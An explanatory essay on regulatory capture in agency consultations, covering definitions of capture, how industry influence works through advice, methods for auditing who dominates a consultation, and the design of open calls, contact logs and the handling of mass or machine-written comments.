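# Designing consultation so that regulated companies do not dominate advice to regulators, with an application to frontier AI rules

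## What regulatory capture is and how it works through advice

Governments leave much of the detail of regulation to specialised agencies, which limit pollution, license medicines and supervise banks. Before an agency settles a rule, it usually consults companies, experts and the public. The companies that the rule would bind tend to have the most to say, and often know the most. Regulatory capture occurs when their influence turns regulation away from the public interest and toward their own.

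An American banking case shows how hard it can be to tell when this has happened. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the primary federal regulator of national banks, proposed two rules that would let federal law override more state law for those banks. The OCC received more than 2,700 comment letters. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports that, excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the proposals, including a majority in every category of respondent except one part of the banking industry. The OCC made some changes but kept the core of its plan.

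### The definition and its test

It is tempting to call this capture and move on. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. On their definition, capture is a process or a result: a regulated industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly or consistently turns regulation, as written or as applied, from serving the public to serving itself. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

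1. A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning a statement of what would serve the public that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. A shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Allegations of capture very often stop short of the third step, because it is hard to document that an industry lobbied against the public interest. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited from a rule is not enough. A company can gain from a rule through an official's mistake, through coincidence, or because what served the public also served the company. Every rule moves money around, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

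Some famous examples of regulatory capture rest on weak evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view of things. As Carpenter and Moss note, the letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence that they did. There is even less support for the claim that quiet pressure from established stations led the Federal Radio Commission to refuse to widen the broadcast band in 1927. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, reports a re-examination of the record that found essentially no evidence of such pressure; every major interest group,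 including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

The OCC case does not clearly pass either. Kwak is critical of the bank deregulation of those years, but he concedes that its defenders could plausibly argue it served the public interest, since banks that did not have to follow fifty different sets of state rules on fees might lend more cheaply. The financial crisis that followed does not settle the matter, because a reasonable policy can turn out badly.

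Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases. The law professor Sidney Shapiro uses a lower one. At a panel discussion described in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, he argued that an agency which frequently adopts rules favouring the companies it regulates "raises at least an inference of capture". Which standard to use depends on what is at stake. Someone who wants to abolish an agency ought to satisfy all three steps, but someone designing a consultation can act on much less evidence, because precautions against capture do not require proof that it has already happened.

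### Weak and strong capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a different policy and a different agency. Moss and Carpenter express this as an inequality, where B is the benefits of a regulation, K is its costs, C is the loss that capture causes, and η is the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having. Without capture, the policy is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below η.

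For example, if benefits are 100, costs are 60 and η is zero, capture that destroys 15 is weak and capture that destroys 50 is strong. If benefits were only 65, anything above 5 would be strong. So a little industry influence can make a marginal rule not worth keeping, while a very useful rule can withstand a good deal of it. Moss and Carpenter suspect, based mostly on American case studies, that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

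Capture can lead to more regulation or less. Earlier theorists worried about established firms obtaining regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common danger now is what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

### How advice carries influence

Campaign money, hopes of a later job in the industry and threats of political retaliation can all sway a regulator, and better consultation will do little to counter them. Other mechanisms of capture work through the advice that regulators receive.

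Classic theories of capture start from unequal stakes. If a rule costs ten companies $5 million each and brings ten million people a benefit of $8 each, the public gains $80 million and the companies lose $50 million. Yet each company has good reason to hire a lawyer, while no member of the public has good reason to spend an afternoon on the rule. Large groups with small individual stakes organise badly, a problem of collective action usually credited to the economist Mancur Olson. George Stigler built this into a theory of regulation in 1971, concluding that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Engstrom (2013) calls capture in this classic sense a structural problem, in that some interests find it harder to organise than others and systematically lose. The prediction is too strong. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull,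 whose case studies of consumer groups show diffuse interests organising far more capably than the theory allows. But these interests still need someone to organise them, and they often have no one when a rule is obscure and technical.

Regulators also depend on the industry for information. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot write an emission standard for a factory without knowing what happens inside it, and the owner holds most of that knowledge. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) describes how even staff who distrust a company's claims seek its help because they want a rule that will survive a court challenge. A company in this position can influence the rule without lying. It can supply carefully selected facts, withhold others, or respond to an awkward question by commissioning another study.

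Regulated companies can also supply too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture, and each step toward it is innocent on its own. American law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives and sets no limit on length. Courts generally won't hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so prudent lawyers raise every objection they can think of, in detail and with attachments. In 1974, one appeals court complained about a record of 238 documents that took up about two and a half feet of shelf. Reading the record takes more work as it grows. A public-interest group must also explain to its donors why the details matter, and at some point it gives up. The agency is left facing a single well-resourced party that can credibly threaten to sue.

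Unlike bribery, Wagner's mechanism works on honest officials, and it may work even when no company intends it. Carpenter and Moss's definition above requires intent, so an unintended flood of information is not strictly capture, though the resulting rule may be just as lopsided. The difference hardly matters for the design of a consultation, because a page limit or a compulsory summary works the same way whatever the motive.

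The last and least visible mechanism is what Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the outlook of the industry they oversee. Kwak argues that this happens because people more readily adopt views from those they see as part of their own group, those of higher status, and those in their social circle. In one experiment, the organisers declared some participants "stars", supposedly for their score in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Shared identity is common in banking. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak also tells of a visitor from a bank's regular supervisor who said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had assumed the visitor was from the new consumer protection bureau.

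This evidence is only suggestive. The experiments involved games with small sums of money, and Kwak himself says it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a regulatory outcome, because an official who shares the industry's view can always give respectable reasons for it.

### Access, voice and influence

Many of the OCC's critics submitted arguments to the consultation, but they did not change the core of the rule. This example shows the difference between access, voice and influence, which discussions of consultation tend to conflate. Access is admission to the consultation. Voice is the ability to argue effectively once admitted, which takes time, money and technical knowledge. Influence is a change in the resulting rule.

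Access, voice, influence and capture are distinct, and each can exist without the next. A patients' group that has a seat on a committee but no one who can read the statistical annex has access but little voice. A manufacturer that gets an arithmetical error corrected has influenced the rule and served the public without capturing the regulator. How often comments change rules is disputed. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes one camp that thinks public comment is largely for show because the decision has already been made, and another that thinks comments do inform rules even though participation is not fully inclusive.

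### Where advice enters the life of a rule

Part of the explanation lies in timing. A typical EPA rule passes through five stages, and advice can enter at each.

1. Agenda. Someone persuades the agency to act, or to reopen what it has done. After the Obama administration issued a rule on the disposal of coal ash and left office, a consortium of electric utilities and industry associations petitioned EPA to revisit parts of it, as Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, recounts.
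2. Draft. Agency staff write the proposal, often in consultation with the companies concerned. In general they need not record these contacts.
3. Comment. The agency publishes the proposal, and anyone may respond in writing by a deadline. From this point it must log its private contacts too.
4. Final text. The agency considers the comments, revises the rule and issues it. Those who object can ask it to reconsider or take it to court.
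5. Guidance. The agency explains how it will interpret and enforce the rule. It can alter such guidance without public notice, sometimes as part of a settlement with a company that has sued.

Public comment comes in the middle of a rulemaking, and much of the bargaining happens before and after it. This is partly because American courts may require an agency to hold another comment period if it makes major changes after the first, so officials try to have the rule nearly finished before they publish the proposal. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied this in EPA's standards for toxic air pollutants, across ninety rulemakings by Jotwell's count. Their most quoted finding is that industry groups had on average 170 times as many informal contacts with EPA before the proposal as public-interest groups had. Senator Elizabeth Warren has used this figure to argue that companies dominate the process,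 and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sen. Warren’s Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* rejects her criticism. Some imbalance is to be expected because industry owns the factories being regulated, and the ratio measures access, which does not by itself show influence, let alone capture.

Later stages of rulemaking can undo what groups achieved during public comment. When EPA made a rule on wood preserving, 267 individuals and groups commented, and Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund won several points. Only three groups went on to court, and neither environmental group was among them. The litigation directly undercut positions that the environmental groups had won, according to a study by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that Wagner, Barnes and Peters cite.

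### Why regulators should hear industry all the same

Regulators should still consult the companies they regulate. A regulator who has never run a furnace may set a limit that no existing furnace can meet, or require a measurement at a point where no instrument will survive. The people who can point out these mistakes work for the company. Their corrections make a rule more workable and more likely to hold up in court, which is why EPA staff are receptive to well-argued technical comments.

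The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues, in Moss and Carpenter's summary, that a regulator in a complex field may have to rely on industry in ways that industry can exploit. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated, so a rule that leans toward industry does not prove that the regulator has stopped pursuing the public interest. This argument clearly applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because their developers know them best.

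The argument applies less when the regulator can check what it is told. Moss and Carpenter note that American drug regulation has largely avoided the problem McCarty describes, and that the more independent public health agencies developed their own scientific expertise. Outside experts help, but less than one would hope. Carpenter warned at the panel that universities, with their many corporate partnerships, are "sometimes as much the problem as the solution".

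### The case against relying on consultation

Some critics think that redesigning consultations does not address the main problem. Mark Calabria, then of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the same panel that "complexity is the friend of industry" because intricate rules are easier for companies to shape and harder for the public to follow. On this view, the remedy is simpler rules, and in some fields none. He cited hairdresser licensing as an example of regulation that raises prices and brings the public little or no benefit. The law professor Neomi Rao objected that nobody can say with confidence what the public interest is, and that Congress should settle more questions itself through the constitutional lawmaking process and delegate fewer to agencies. Others would rely on judges, who have secure tenure and less to gain from pleasing an industry.

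Simplicity seems the best of these remedies, and it helps consultation too, since more people can comment on a rule they can understand. The others have limits. Courts act only after a rule exists and only if someone with legal standing sues, and according to Wagner, the prospect of litigation is why the record fills with paper in the first place. Deregulation cures capture when firms are using a rule to keep rivals out, but it gives them what they want when they are trying to get rid of the rule. A legislature also hears from lobbyists, and it would still need someone to tell it what the furnace can do.

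The sceptics are right that no form of consultation can affect a deal made outside it. Regulators who consult can still choose from five main forms, or combine them.

| Form | How it works |
|---|---|
| Open call for comments | The regulator publishes a question or a draft, and anyone may answer. |
| Expert panel | The regulator or legislator selects specialists to advise on technical questions. |
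| Patient or consumer council | People who use a product or service, or organisations that speak for them, advise the regulator. |
| Funded advocate | Someone receives money to argue the public's side, in the fullest version (tripartism) with the same information and seat at the table as the company. |
| Citizens' panel | A group drawn by lot to mirror the population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. |

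## How to measure who dominates a consultation

To check whether companies dominated a consultation, an auditor needs the list of participants, their submissions, the draft rule and the final rule. Some regulators publish all of these, and others release them only on request. Beyers and Arras (2019) studied ten European Union agencies for *Who feeds information to regulators?*. They found nothing about past consultations on four of the agencies' websites and had to ask for the lists.

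The audit has three steps: classifying the participants, computing their shares, and comparing the draft with the final text. The shares measure access, and the comparison gives evidence of influence. Voice is harder to measure, though the technical content of the submissions gives some idea of it.

### Step 1: Classify the participants

Beyers and Arras sorted participants into five types, which suit most consultations.

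| Type | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Regulated business | Companies that the rule would bind, and their associations |
| Other business | Companies outside the regulated industry, such as car makers when the rule is about chemicals |
| Non-business interests | Organisations that speak for consumers, patients, workers, rights or the environment |
| Experts | Professional associations, hospitals, research institutes |
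| Public authorities | Governments and other regulators |

The researchers used the United Nations' list of industry codes to decide which companies belonged to the industry that each agency regulates. For a single rule, it is enough to ask whether the rule would bind the participant. The researchers got most of their information from participants' own websites. When the websites were not enough, they used sources such as the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their interests, or the submissions themselves. A second coder checked every classification, and the team met to settle the doubtful ones.

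Legal form is a poor guide to a participant's type, because an industry association may legally be a non-profit and still exist to serve companies. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024), a draft study of American financial rules, therefore counts such associations as profit-seeking. The auditor should also find out who funds each participant, because some non-profits take industry money and, as Beyers and Arras warn, some experts depend on regulated companies for research grants. It is best to record funding in a separate column and compute the shares twice, once by type alone and once with industry-funded participants counted as industry. If the two results differ much, the auditor should examine the funding more closely.

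None of the five types fits a private individual, so a consultation that attracts many individuals needs a sixth type. The auditor must also decide whether to count comments or participants. Carpenter and colleagues collected 264,709 comments on rules made under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, but could match only 52,672 to organisations, 5,869 in total. They set individuals' comments aside because most were form letters, and an organisation is almost always behind a form-letter campaign. An auditor can count such a campaign as one participant and note how many people signed.

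### Step 2: Compute the shares and the concentration index

The concentration index, or HHI (for Herfindahl–Hirschman index), is the sum of the squared shares of each type:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The index is 1 if every participant is of the same type and 1/N if N types take part equally, so the lowest possible value with five types is 0.20. The calculation below uses Beyers and Arras's figures for all the European Banking Authority's consultations in 2013 and 2014 combined.

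| Type | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated business | 0.862 | 0.7430 |
| Other business | 0.088 | 0.0077 |
| Non-business interests | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| Experts | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| Public authorities | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| **HHI** | | **0.75** |

Beyers and Arras give 0.80 for the same agency. The figures differ because they computed the index for each consultation and then took the average, whereas the table pools all the participants first. Pooling makes the mix look more even. For example, two consultations might have ten participants each. If all ten in the first are banks, its index is 1. If the second has seven banks and three consumer groups, its index is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The average is 0.79. Pooling the twenty participants gives 85% banks and 15% consumer groups, for an index of about 0.75.

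The gap can be much wider. For the European Medicines Agency, the pooled shares give 0.37 but the published average is 0.62, so a typical consultation was far more one-sided than the pooled figure suggests. Part of this gap arises because small consultations tend to score higher. The agency's drew about seven participants each, and a consultation with a single participant scores 1 whoever that participant is. The pooled figure is better for measuring whom an agency hears from over the years, while the average is better for measuring how mixed a single consultation tends to be.

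The index does not show which type dominates. A consultation with only environmental groups scores 1, and so does one with only oil companies. In Beyers and Arras's data, chemicals and aviation have similar averages, 0.47 and 0.44. But the largest group in the chemicals consultations was business outside the regulated industry, at 46%, while in aviation it was the regulated industry, at 50%, followed by public authorities at 32%.

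The index also depends on how finely the auditor divides participants into types. Merging the two business types in the banking table raises it from 0.75 to 0.90, even though the participants are the same. The index also does not measure disagreement within a type. For example, the regulated companies in Beyers and Arras's energy consultations included both renewable and fossil-fuel producers. For these reasons, an auditor should always publish the shares with the index.

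The count should cover meetings as well as written comments, because an audit of comments alone can miss most of the imbalance. In EPA's rulemakings on toxic air pollutants, industry supplied 81% of the comments and public-interest groups 4%, a ratio of about twenty to one, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. *Rulemaking in the Shade* found a ratio of 170 to one for informal contacts before EPA proposed the rules.

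A head count also gives a one-page letter the same weight as an 84-page submission from a credit rating agency. To measure voice, Carpenter and colleagues counted the legal citations in each comment and the terms found in a dictionary of finance and banking. Nearly every comment from a company worth more than $50 billion contained over 100 of these terms. Researchers can do the same in another field with a suitable glossary, although jargon is only a rough sign of a good argument.

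### Step 3: Compare the draft with the final text

To measure influence, the auditor lists every change that each participant requested, then compares the draft with the final rule and marks each request as accepted, partly accepted or refused. Ideally, whoever marks a request does not know who made it. Two people should mark a sample independently, because judgements about long documents vary. When two of Beyers and Arras's coders rated the complexity of consultation documents, their agreement was 0.87 for the short announcements but only 0.62 for the full papers (1 is perfect agreement).

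*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of commenters' influence on final rules, analysed almost 1,700 comments, from 1994 to 2001, on more than 30 US federal transport and labour rules. It found that business comments influenced the content of the final rules but non-business comments did not, and that business had more influence when its share of the comments was larger. The Center for American Progress puts that share at more than 57%, against 6% for public-interest groups. Six percent of 1,700 is about 100 comments, or roughly three per rule, so the study had little data for detecting any influence those groups may have had.

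The size of business influence is also unclear. In *Failure to Capture*, Scheffler (2020) argues that the academic literature gives little guidance on how far businesses get the outcomes they want. He examined a major 2015 US rule on railway tank cars, found several limits on what businesses could achieve, and concluded that they do not routinely exert anything close to systematic control over rulemaking. One rule is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but he is right that a consistent bias can still be small.

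Software can now compare far more text. Carpenter and colleagues scored each comment on the Dodd-Frank rules by counting the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final document but not in the draft. Wealthier companies scored higher than similar but less wealthy ones, while the pattern for non-profits was less clear. Each additional legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words of shared text. Yet one of the five highest scorers was Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group. It asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to extend a rule from banks' own investments to those of their top employees, and the SEC did so.

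Shared wording is an imperfect sign of influence. The company and the agency may both have copied a third source. The count also includes the preamble, where an agency discusses the comments it received, so an agency that repeats an argument to reject it could raise the commenter's score. Deletions are also hard to detect this way, although a deletion may be what a company wanted. Software can help find passages worth reading, but a person still has to read them. Other research has also reached different results. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study of thousands of comments on SEC rules in which an organisation's resources did not appear to affect its success.

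The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes work by political scientist Maraam Dwidar, who finds that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. If a consumer group and a company submit a joint letter, the auditor should record one request and both signatories.

A comparison that starts from the published draft misses the bargaining that came before it. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski's *Democratizing Rule Development* also describes that bargaining as decisive for many rules. A company that has already persuaded officials to leave out a testing requirement has no reason to comment on it later, and the audit will show no change. The comparison should start from an earlier document, such as an options paper or a preliminary call for evidence, if one exists.

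### Why a higher success rate does not prove capture

Suppose an audit of an invented rule produces these results.

| | Requests | Accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| NGOs | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Industry won 24 of the 40 changes it requested (60%), while the NGOs won 3 of 10 (30%). Industry also won 89% of the 27 accepted changes, but mostly because it made more requests. If the NGOs had also succeeded 60% of the time, they would have won six changes, and industry would still have had 80% of the total. A regulator worried about this result should look first at why the NGOs made so few requests.

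The numbers are also small, so a gap of this size in one consultation could be luck. If officials had picked 27 of the 50 requests at random, the NGOs would have got three or fewer about 9% of the time. The same gap in each of ten consultations would almost certainly not be luck.

Even a reliable gap in success rates can have explanations other than industry dominance. Industry's requests may be better, since companies are well placed to spot errors in a draft. A company's lawyer may also leave out anything the regulator is sure to refuse, while an NGO may ask for a complete ban because its members expect it to, so the rates partly measure how much each side asks for. Conversely, lawyers who raise every possible objection to prepare for a lawsuit can lower industry's success rate. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, has a related problem, because groups may decide whether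 to mobilise based on how likely they think they are to win.

An auditor can reduce the problem by looking only at provisions on which industry and NGOs asked for opposite things. The regulator could not satisfy both, and differences in how much each side asked for matter less. The audit should also weigh what each change does. Of the 24 changes that industry won, perhaps 14 corrected errors, six cut costs without reducing protection, and four, which deserve most of the auditor's time, delayed the rule or exempted someone from it.

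Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the auditor would need evidence of three things to call them capture: what would serve the public, a policy shift away from it, and deliberate industry action that helped cause the shift. For a two-year delay, the auditor might need an independent estimate comparing the harm done in those two years with the cost of a faster start. The auditor would also need records of what the industry did and when, such as meeting logs, successive drafts, and internal memos giving officials' reasons.

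Someone else's influence may explain the same records. Moss and Carpenter describe Christopher Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service, an American agency that many people regard as a typical case of capture. Carrigan found that pressure in the industry's favour also came from voters and from the legislators who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. Moss and Carpenter also describe a study of mine safety, which found that political appointees affected the regulator's actions beyond any influence from the industry. If a minister had already decided on the delay, the company's request for it may have made no difference.

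### Warning signs

There is no accepted threshold for any of the signs below, so the most useful comparison is with the same regulator's other consultations.

- Regulated companies and their associations make up most of the participants, and non-business interests are few or absent.
- Several apparently independent participants take money from the regulated industry.
- Officials met companies often before publishing the draft, or kept no record of whom they met.
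- The rule rests on company data that nobody outside the industry has checked.
- The final text adopts a company's wording, and the regulator gives no reason for the change.
- Industry nearly always wins on provisions where companies and public-interest groups asked for opposite things.
- The changes that industry wins are mostly delays, exemptions and weaker limits, with few corrections of fact.
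- Public-interest groups commented on earlier rules and have stopped.
- The same pattern appears in one rule after another.

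## Running an open call for comments

An open call costs little and anyone can respond, but the mix of participants depends on who chooses to. Beyers and Arras identified 2,677 participants in 358 consultations that EU agencies held in 2013 and 2014. Some took part more than once, for a total of 6,442 participations.

| Type | Share of participations | Consultations with no participant of this type |
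|---|---|---|
| Regulated business | 57.7% | 7% |
| Other business | 14.3% | 44% |
| Public authorities | 12.3% | 38% |
| Experts | 10.7% | 44% |
| Non-business interests | 5.0% | 70% |

In seven out of ten consultations, the agency heard from no consumer group, trade union or environmental organisation. About two-thirds of the participants took part in only one consultation, while 115 took part in ten or more.

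The designer of an open call decides when to hold it, how to word it, which questions to ask, how long to keep it open and how to process the replies. Beyers and Arras tested all but the last by comparing consultations that differed in them. The agencies, not the researchers, chose these designs, so a consultation that drew more consumer groups may have done so because of its subject rather than its design.

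### When to consult

Some of the consultations were held early to get advice on policy. In 2013, the EU's insurance and pensions agency asked how a single market for personal pensions might work. Most came late and concerned the details of applying an existing law, as with the telecoms regulators' guidelines on mobile roaming. Beyers and Arras estimate that non-business interests made up 9% of participants in early consultations and 3% in late ones, while experts made up 23% and 12%. One likely reason is that legislators have settled the main points by the late stage. The remaining details can matter a great deal to a company, but a small charity will probably spend its time on other work.

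The threefold difference amounts to about one extra organisation in an average consultation of 18 participants. The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of five and two percentage points. Regulated companies still made up 48% of participants in the early consultations, and they may have had just as much influence there.

Consulting early also makes it harder for people to comment, because nobody has written the rule yet. A regulator with enough time should therefore consult twice, first on a short paper setting out the options and then on the draft. An auditor can later compare the draft with the options paper.

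### How to word the call

The researchers rated each announcement on a four-point scale from "very simple" to "very complex", according to how easily a lay person could tell what the consultation was about. Non-business interests made up an estimated 7% of participants when the announcement was very simple and 2% when it was very complex. Their share at the two middle ratings did not differ significantly from their share at "very simple". The complexity of the announcement had no clear effect on the share of experts or of other businesses.

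It therefore seems worth rewriting an announcement that only a specialist could follow, but simplifying one that is already readable would help less. Even the apparent effect of very complex wording may be partly due to complex subjects, since a call about bank capital is hard to write simply. Beyers and Arras acknowledge that their ratings cannot fully separate the effect of wording from that of subject.

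A plain announcement also helps only with the first step, because a tenants' association that understands it still has to answer the full consultation paper. The researchers rated 78% of the full papers as complex or very complex, against 51% of the announcements. One official told them that the agency published summaries for citizens but found it hard to reach beyond specialists because "we are away from the people who feel the benefits of this".

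A call for comments should open with what would change, for whom, and what the regulator has yet to decide. A consumer group can see why it should read on from "We may let banks charge customers for closing an account, and we have not decided whether to cap the charge", but not from a reference to draft technical standards under Article 14(3).

### Which questions to ask

About a third of the consultations asked specific questions, and the rest invited comments on a document. Beyers and Arras found no clear effect of this choice on the mix of participants. They had expected specific questions to help organisations with few staff, because ticking boxes takes less work than writing a position paper.

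The regulator can therefore choose a format for other reasons. Specific questions make the replies easier to compare, but they limit what people talk about. If nine out of ten questions are about the cost of compliance, companies will write most of the useful answers, whatever the format. A better list would also cover what harm people have seen, who might lose from the rule, and what evidence would show that a company's cost estimate is wrong. The last question should be open, in case the regulator has missed something.

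### How long to keep it open

The EU consultations lasted 80 days on average, and ranged from a week to well over a year. Duration had no significant effect on the mix of participants. However, the analysis controlled for the number of participants, and consultations with more participants tended to be more mixed. A longer period could therefore still improve the mix by bringing in more people, and this analysis would not detect that effect.

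American evidence suggests that public-interest groups find deadlines harder to meet than industry does. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters found that 19% of public-interest groups' comments on air-toxics rules arrived late, compared with 9.5% of industry's. The comment periods typically lasted 60 to 90 days. A regulator can ease this problem with little effort by announcing consultations a few months ahead, so that small organisations can set time aside. It can also accept late comments, provided others can reply to anything important in them.

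### How little wording and format achieve

None of these choices did much to change who took part. Non-business interests made up more than a tenth of participants in only 15% of the EU consultations. Plain wording and early timing are still worthwhile because they take little effort, but each was associated with only about one more organisation in a consultation of average size. Beyers and Arras conclude that an agency's circumstances matter more than the design of a single call. For instance, older agencies attracted a more even mix of participants, as measured by the concentration index. But the analysis covered only nine agencies, each regulating a different subject, such as food or banking, so the effect of an agency's age is hard to separate from the effect of its subject.

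An open call also cannot bring in comments from organisations that do not exist. In 2010, members of the European Parliament worried that hardly anyone was countering the banks' lobbyists and called for a new organisation, Finance Watch, to build expertise on the public's side. In 2013 and 2014, non-business interests were still almost absent from the European Banking Authority's consultations.

Publicity might help where organisations exist but have not noticed the rule. Public-interest groups sent an average of 9.7 comments on each air-toxics rule that major newspapers covered, and 1.4 on each of the others. But about 60% of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, so the groups' interest may have led to the coverage. A more direct approach is to list the organisations that ought to have a view, telephone them before the call opens, and ask those that decline why. A better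 announcement will not help organisations that have no one who can read the paper.

### Contacts before the draft is published

Even a well-designed call for comments may come too late, as a study of EPA's air-toxics rules suggests. Wagner, Barnes and Peters based the study on counts from the official records of ninety rules that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009.

| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
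|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the draft | 35 | 2.4 |

The first row gives a ratio of 120 to one, lower than the researchers' own figure of 170, but the imbalance is extreme either way. For each rule, EPA's formal requests for information led to another 86 exchanges with industry, and EPA had nine contacts with state regulators. In total, EPA had 178 contacts per rule before the draft.

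EPA initiated more than a third of its informal written contacts with companies. It spent nearly four years on an average draft, which gave companies plenty of time to contribute. *Rulemaking in the Shade* quotes one corporate official who spent about nine months preparing a 300-page document, including a draft regulation, and gave it to EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said, though lobbyists may overstate their own influence.

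EPA's revisions after the draft appeared also favored industry. The agency made about 13 significant changes to the average rule in response to comments, and 83% of them weakened it. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

These figures on changes are less reliable than the counts of contacts. EPA's explanations seldom named the commenter, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. The people classifying the changes often disagreed, with a reliability score as low as 0.36 for changes that favoured public-interest groups. The method also could not distinguish a large concession from a small one.

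It is even harder to tell whether the final rules were too weak. EPA might have drafted stricter rules than it wanted so that it had room to bargain. The researchers doubt this, partly because courts review each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry. Courts ruled on six of the rules, and environmental groups won five of those cases. But groups with little money presumably sue over the worst rules, so the other 84 may have been better.

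Public-interest groups were also more active than the table suggests. EPA issued 73% of the rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed deadlines, and the researchers believe that public-interest groups brought most or all of those lawsuits. Winning them may have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends more on the companies that already have the data. State regulators also provided some balance. The researchers read state comments on 35 of the rules and found that states mostly argued for more protection, although they often disagreed with one another.

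These counts exist only because EPA chose to record its early contacts. A regulator can do this routinely by keeping a contact log. In 2014 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies keep such a log once a draft is out and disclose who took part in each conversation, when and where it happened, and what they discussed. For the period before the draft, ACUS recommended no restrictions and made disclosure optional, because early conversations help an agency gather information and are less likely to cause unfairness.

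The air-toxics figures cast doubt on the second reason, because the imbalance was by far the greatest before the draft. ACUS has a good case against restricting early contacts, but agencies can log them without restricting them. In 1995 the Clinton administration told agencies to abolish rules limiting contact before a draft, except rules that simply required disclosure of the time, place, purpose and participants of meetings.

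A log should begin on the day that work on the rule begins. Each entry needs only a few details:

- the date, the place and the people present, with the organisations they represented
- who asked for the contact
- the subject, in a sentence or two
- any documents that changed hands, with a general description in place of trade secrets

For a rule like those in the study, this would mean about one entry a week. The regulator should publish the log no later than the draft, and a senior official should review it about once a month until then. If the official sees forty meetings with manufacturers and none with patients, there is still time to arrange meetings with patients. ACUS also suggests holding a public meeting when an agency cannot meet everyone who asks. If important new information arrives privately after the comment period, it suggests disclosing it so that others can respond.

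Meeting logs show an imbalance but do not correct it, and some conversations will move to unlogged settings such as conference dinners. Companies may also be less frank when they know a meeting will appear in a public record, which is a good reason to keep the description of each meeting's subject short.

### Mass campaigns and fake comments

Most consultations attract too few people, but a few attract millions. The EPA's 2014 Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon emissions from power stations, drew more than 4 million comments, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, drew more than 20 million.

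Many of the net-neutrality comments were fake. In 2021 the New York Attorney General exposed a secret campaign, funded by the broadband industry, that submitted millions of paid-for comments to create a false impression of public opposition to net-neutrality rules. Free Press, which campaigns for those rules, described these findings and urged agencies not to treat real mass comments as fraudulent. It is right, because ten thousand people who sign the same letter may all mean what it says.

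ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) separates three problems that can all turn up in the same consultation.

| Problem | What it is | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Mass comments | Comments in large volumes, often identical | Use software to group the duplicates, accept one letter with many signatures, and include duplicates in the published total |
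| Computer-generated comments | Comments whose substance comes from software | Check that a human is submitting the comment, and label any that software is known to have written |
| Falsely attributed comments | Comments in the name of someone who did not send them | Let that person have the comment anonymised or removed, even after the deadline, and record the change |

ACUS took no position on how much weight an agency should give to the number of comments on each side. An agency should usually give it very little. Commenters select themselves, and a campaign's total depends heavily on its mailing list. A million copies of a letter contain one argument, along with some evidence that many people care about the issue. If the regulator wants to know what the public thinks, it can survey a random sample, which will cost less than processing a million letters. Ignoring the totals also removes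 much of the incentive to fake comments, although politicians may still quote the totals.

Letters in a campaign can still contain something new. Someone might add a paragraph to the standard letter describing how a dialysis machine stops working when the internet connection fails. Duplicate-detection software should therefore pick out any text that differs from the standard letter, and an official should read it.

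### Comments written by machines

The ACUS advice dates from before chatbots were in common use, and some of it is out of date. Software that looks for identical wording will miss a campaign in which a language model words one argument in ten thousand different ways. A test that the sender is human does not stop a person from submitting text that a machine wrote.

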